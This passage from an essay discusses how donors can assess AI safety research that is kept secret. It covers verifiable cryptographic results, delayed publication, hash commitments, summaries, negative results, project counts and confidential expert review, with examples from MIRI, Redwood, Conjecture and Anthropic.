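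Another advantage of cryptography over most safety research is that people can sometimes check a result without learning the method. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a complete attack is extremely easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A sceptic could also test the attack without seeing the code, by choosing a key and asking the company to break it. Green added that smaller improvements are harder to check. A computer can verify a proof, but human experts often still have to check that it proves the right thing.

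A researcher can prove that a secret attack on an encryption scheme works by using it to decrypt a message. MIRI couldn't have offered donors a similar test, because no such demonstration could confirm a theory of safe AI. Donors therefore had to take more on trust.

### What a donor can learn from partial disclosure

An organisation that can't publish everything can still delay publication, release a summary, report its failures or show the details to a few people, and donors can learn something different from each.

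Delayed release works best when something specific will make publication safe. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems to the new cryptographic standards by mid-2027, and once most of the internet has followed, the companies' methods will be much less dangerous. Without a date or condition, a delay can easily become permanent. Larks knew of a result that MIRI had withheld in 2010 and, as far as Larks knew, never released. Until publication, a donor knows only that the organisation has promised to publish. Afterwards, the donor can judge the research and whether the organisation keeps its promises, which is useful when it asks to delay publishing other research.

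An organisation can make its promise more credible by posting a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Once the document is published, anyone can repeat the calculation to check that it hasn't changed. But the organisation must mix in random text before calculating the hash, or outsiders may guess a short message. Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* describes how Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on an Anthropic paper, posted a hash of its title without adding random text. Someone worked out the title by the next morning. Even a secure hash proves only that the document existed, so a donor shouldn't assume that it contains anything good.

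Summaries of secret research are easy to write, but they depend heavily on who writes them. In December 2019 MIRI said its secret research was making "steady progress", but admitted it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later it gave up on the main project. The earlier summary was probably sincere, since researchers are often too hopeful about their own work, but it gave donors little warning. Donors can use a summary to learn what a group is trying to do and to compare its forecasts with what happened. But a summary is poor evidence that the research is good unless someone independent has compared it with the full results.

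Donors learn more from negative results, because an organisation gains little from inventing a failure. Redwood publicly explained how its first large project had fallen short, in enough detail for Omega and Jacob Steinhardt to argue about what had gone wrong. MIRI announced its failure too, but didn't publish the underlying research, so other people couldn't learn which approaches to avoid. A donor can conclude from a detailed negative result that the group did real work and is willing to admit mistakes, but not that its secret projects went any better.

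Donors would learn most from failures if they also knew how many projects the group had attempted. A laboratory could publish a yearly count of projects it started, published, abandoned and withheld, with a reason for each one it withheld. In the earlier example, donors would see that 2 projects were dangerous and 10 had produced little. An independent reader could check a random sample of the reasons. Conjecture's policy would have ruled this out, because it aimed to keep even the number of secret projects from people without a need to know. A rough total would rarely help a competitor build anything, so this restriction seems excessive.

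Trusted researchers can judge secret work directly through confidential review. Anthropic took this approach with another set of cryptographic results, on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the newer standards. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, reports that Anthropic showed the results privately to several cryptographers in November, before releasing them. A group of respected experts then published an assessment that found no practical break of any standard in use. Rumours had spread before the release, and the experts' opinion carried more weight than Anthropic's reassurance alone would have.

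Every extra reader makes a leak more likely. By Conjecture's calculation, three reviewers who each have a 99 per cent chance of keeping a secret add about a 3 per cent risk, while three with a 95 per cent chance add about 14 per cent. For most safety research, even a 14 per cent risk seems worth taking to get an independent opinion. For a working attack on the internet's encryption, that risk would be far too high, and the company should choose fewer readers and have them work on its own computers.

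Donors also need to know what the reviewers were asked to judge. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and others as outside advisers, but their job would have been to decide whether research was safe to publish. They could also have told donors whether the research was good. If reviewers are competent, independent and free to report an unfavourable opinion, a donor can reasonably rely on a favourable one. A donor who hears only that respected people have seen the research learns very little, because those people may have thought it was harmless but not worth funding.
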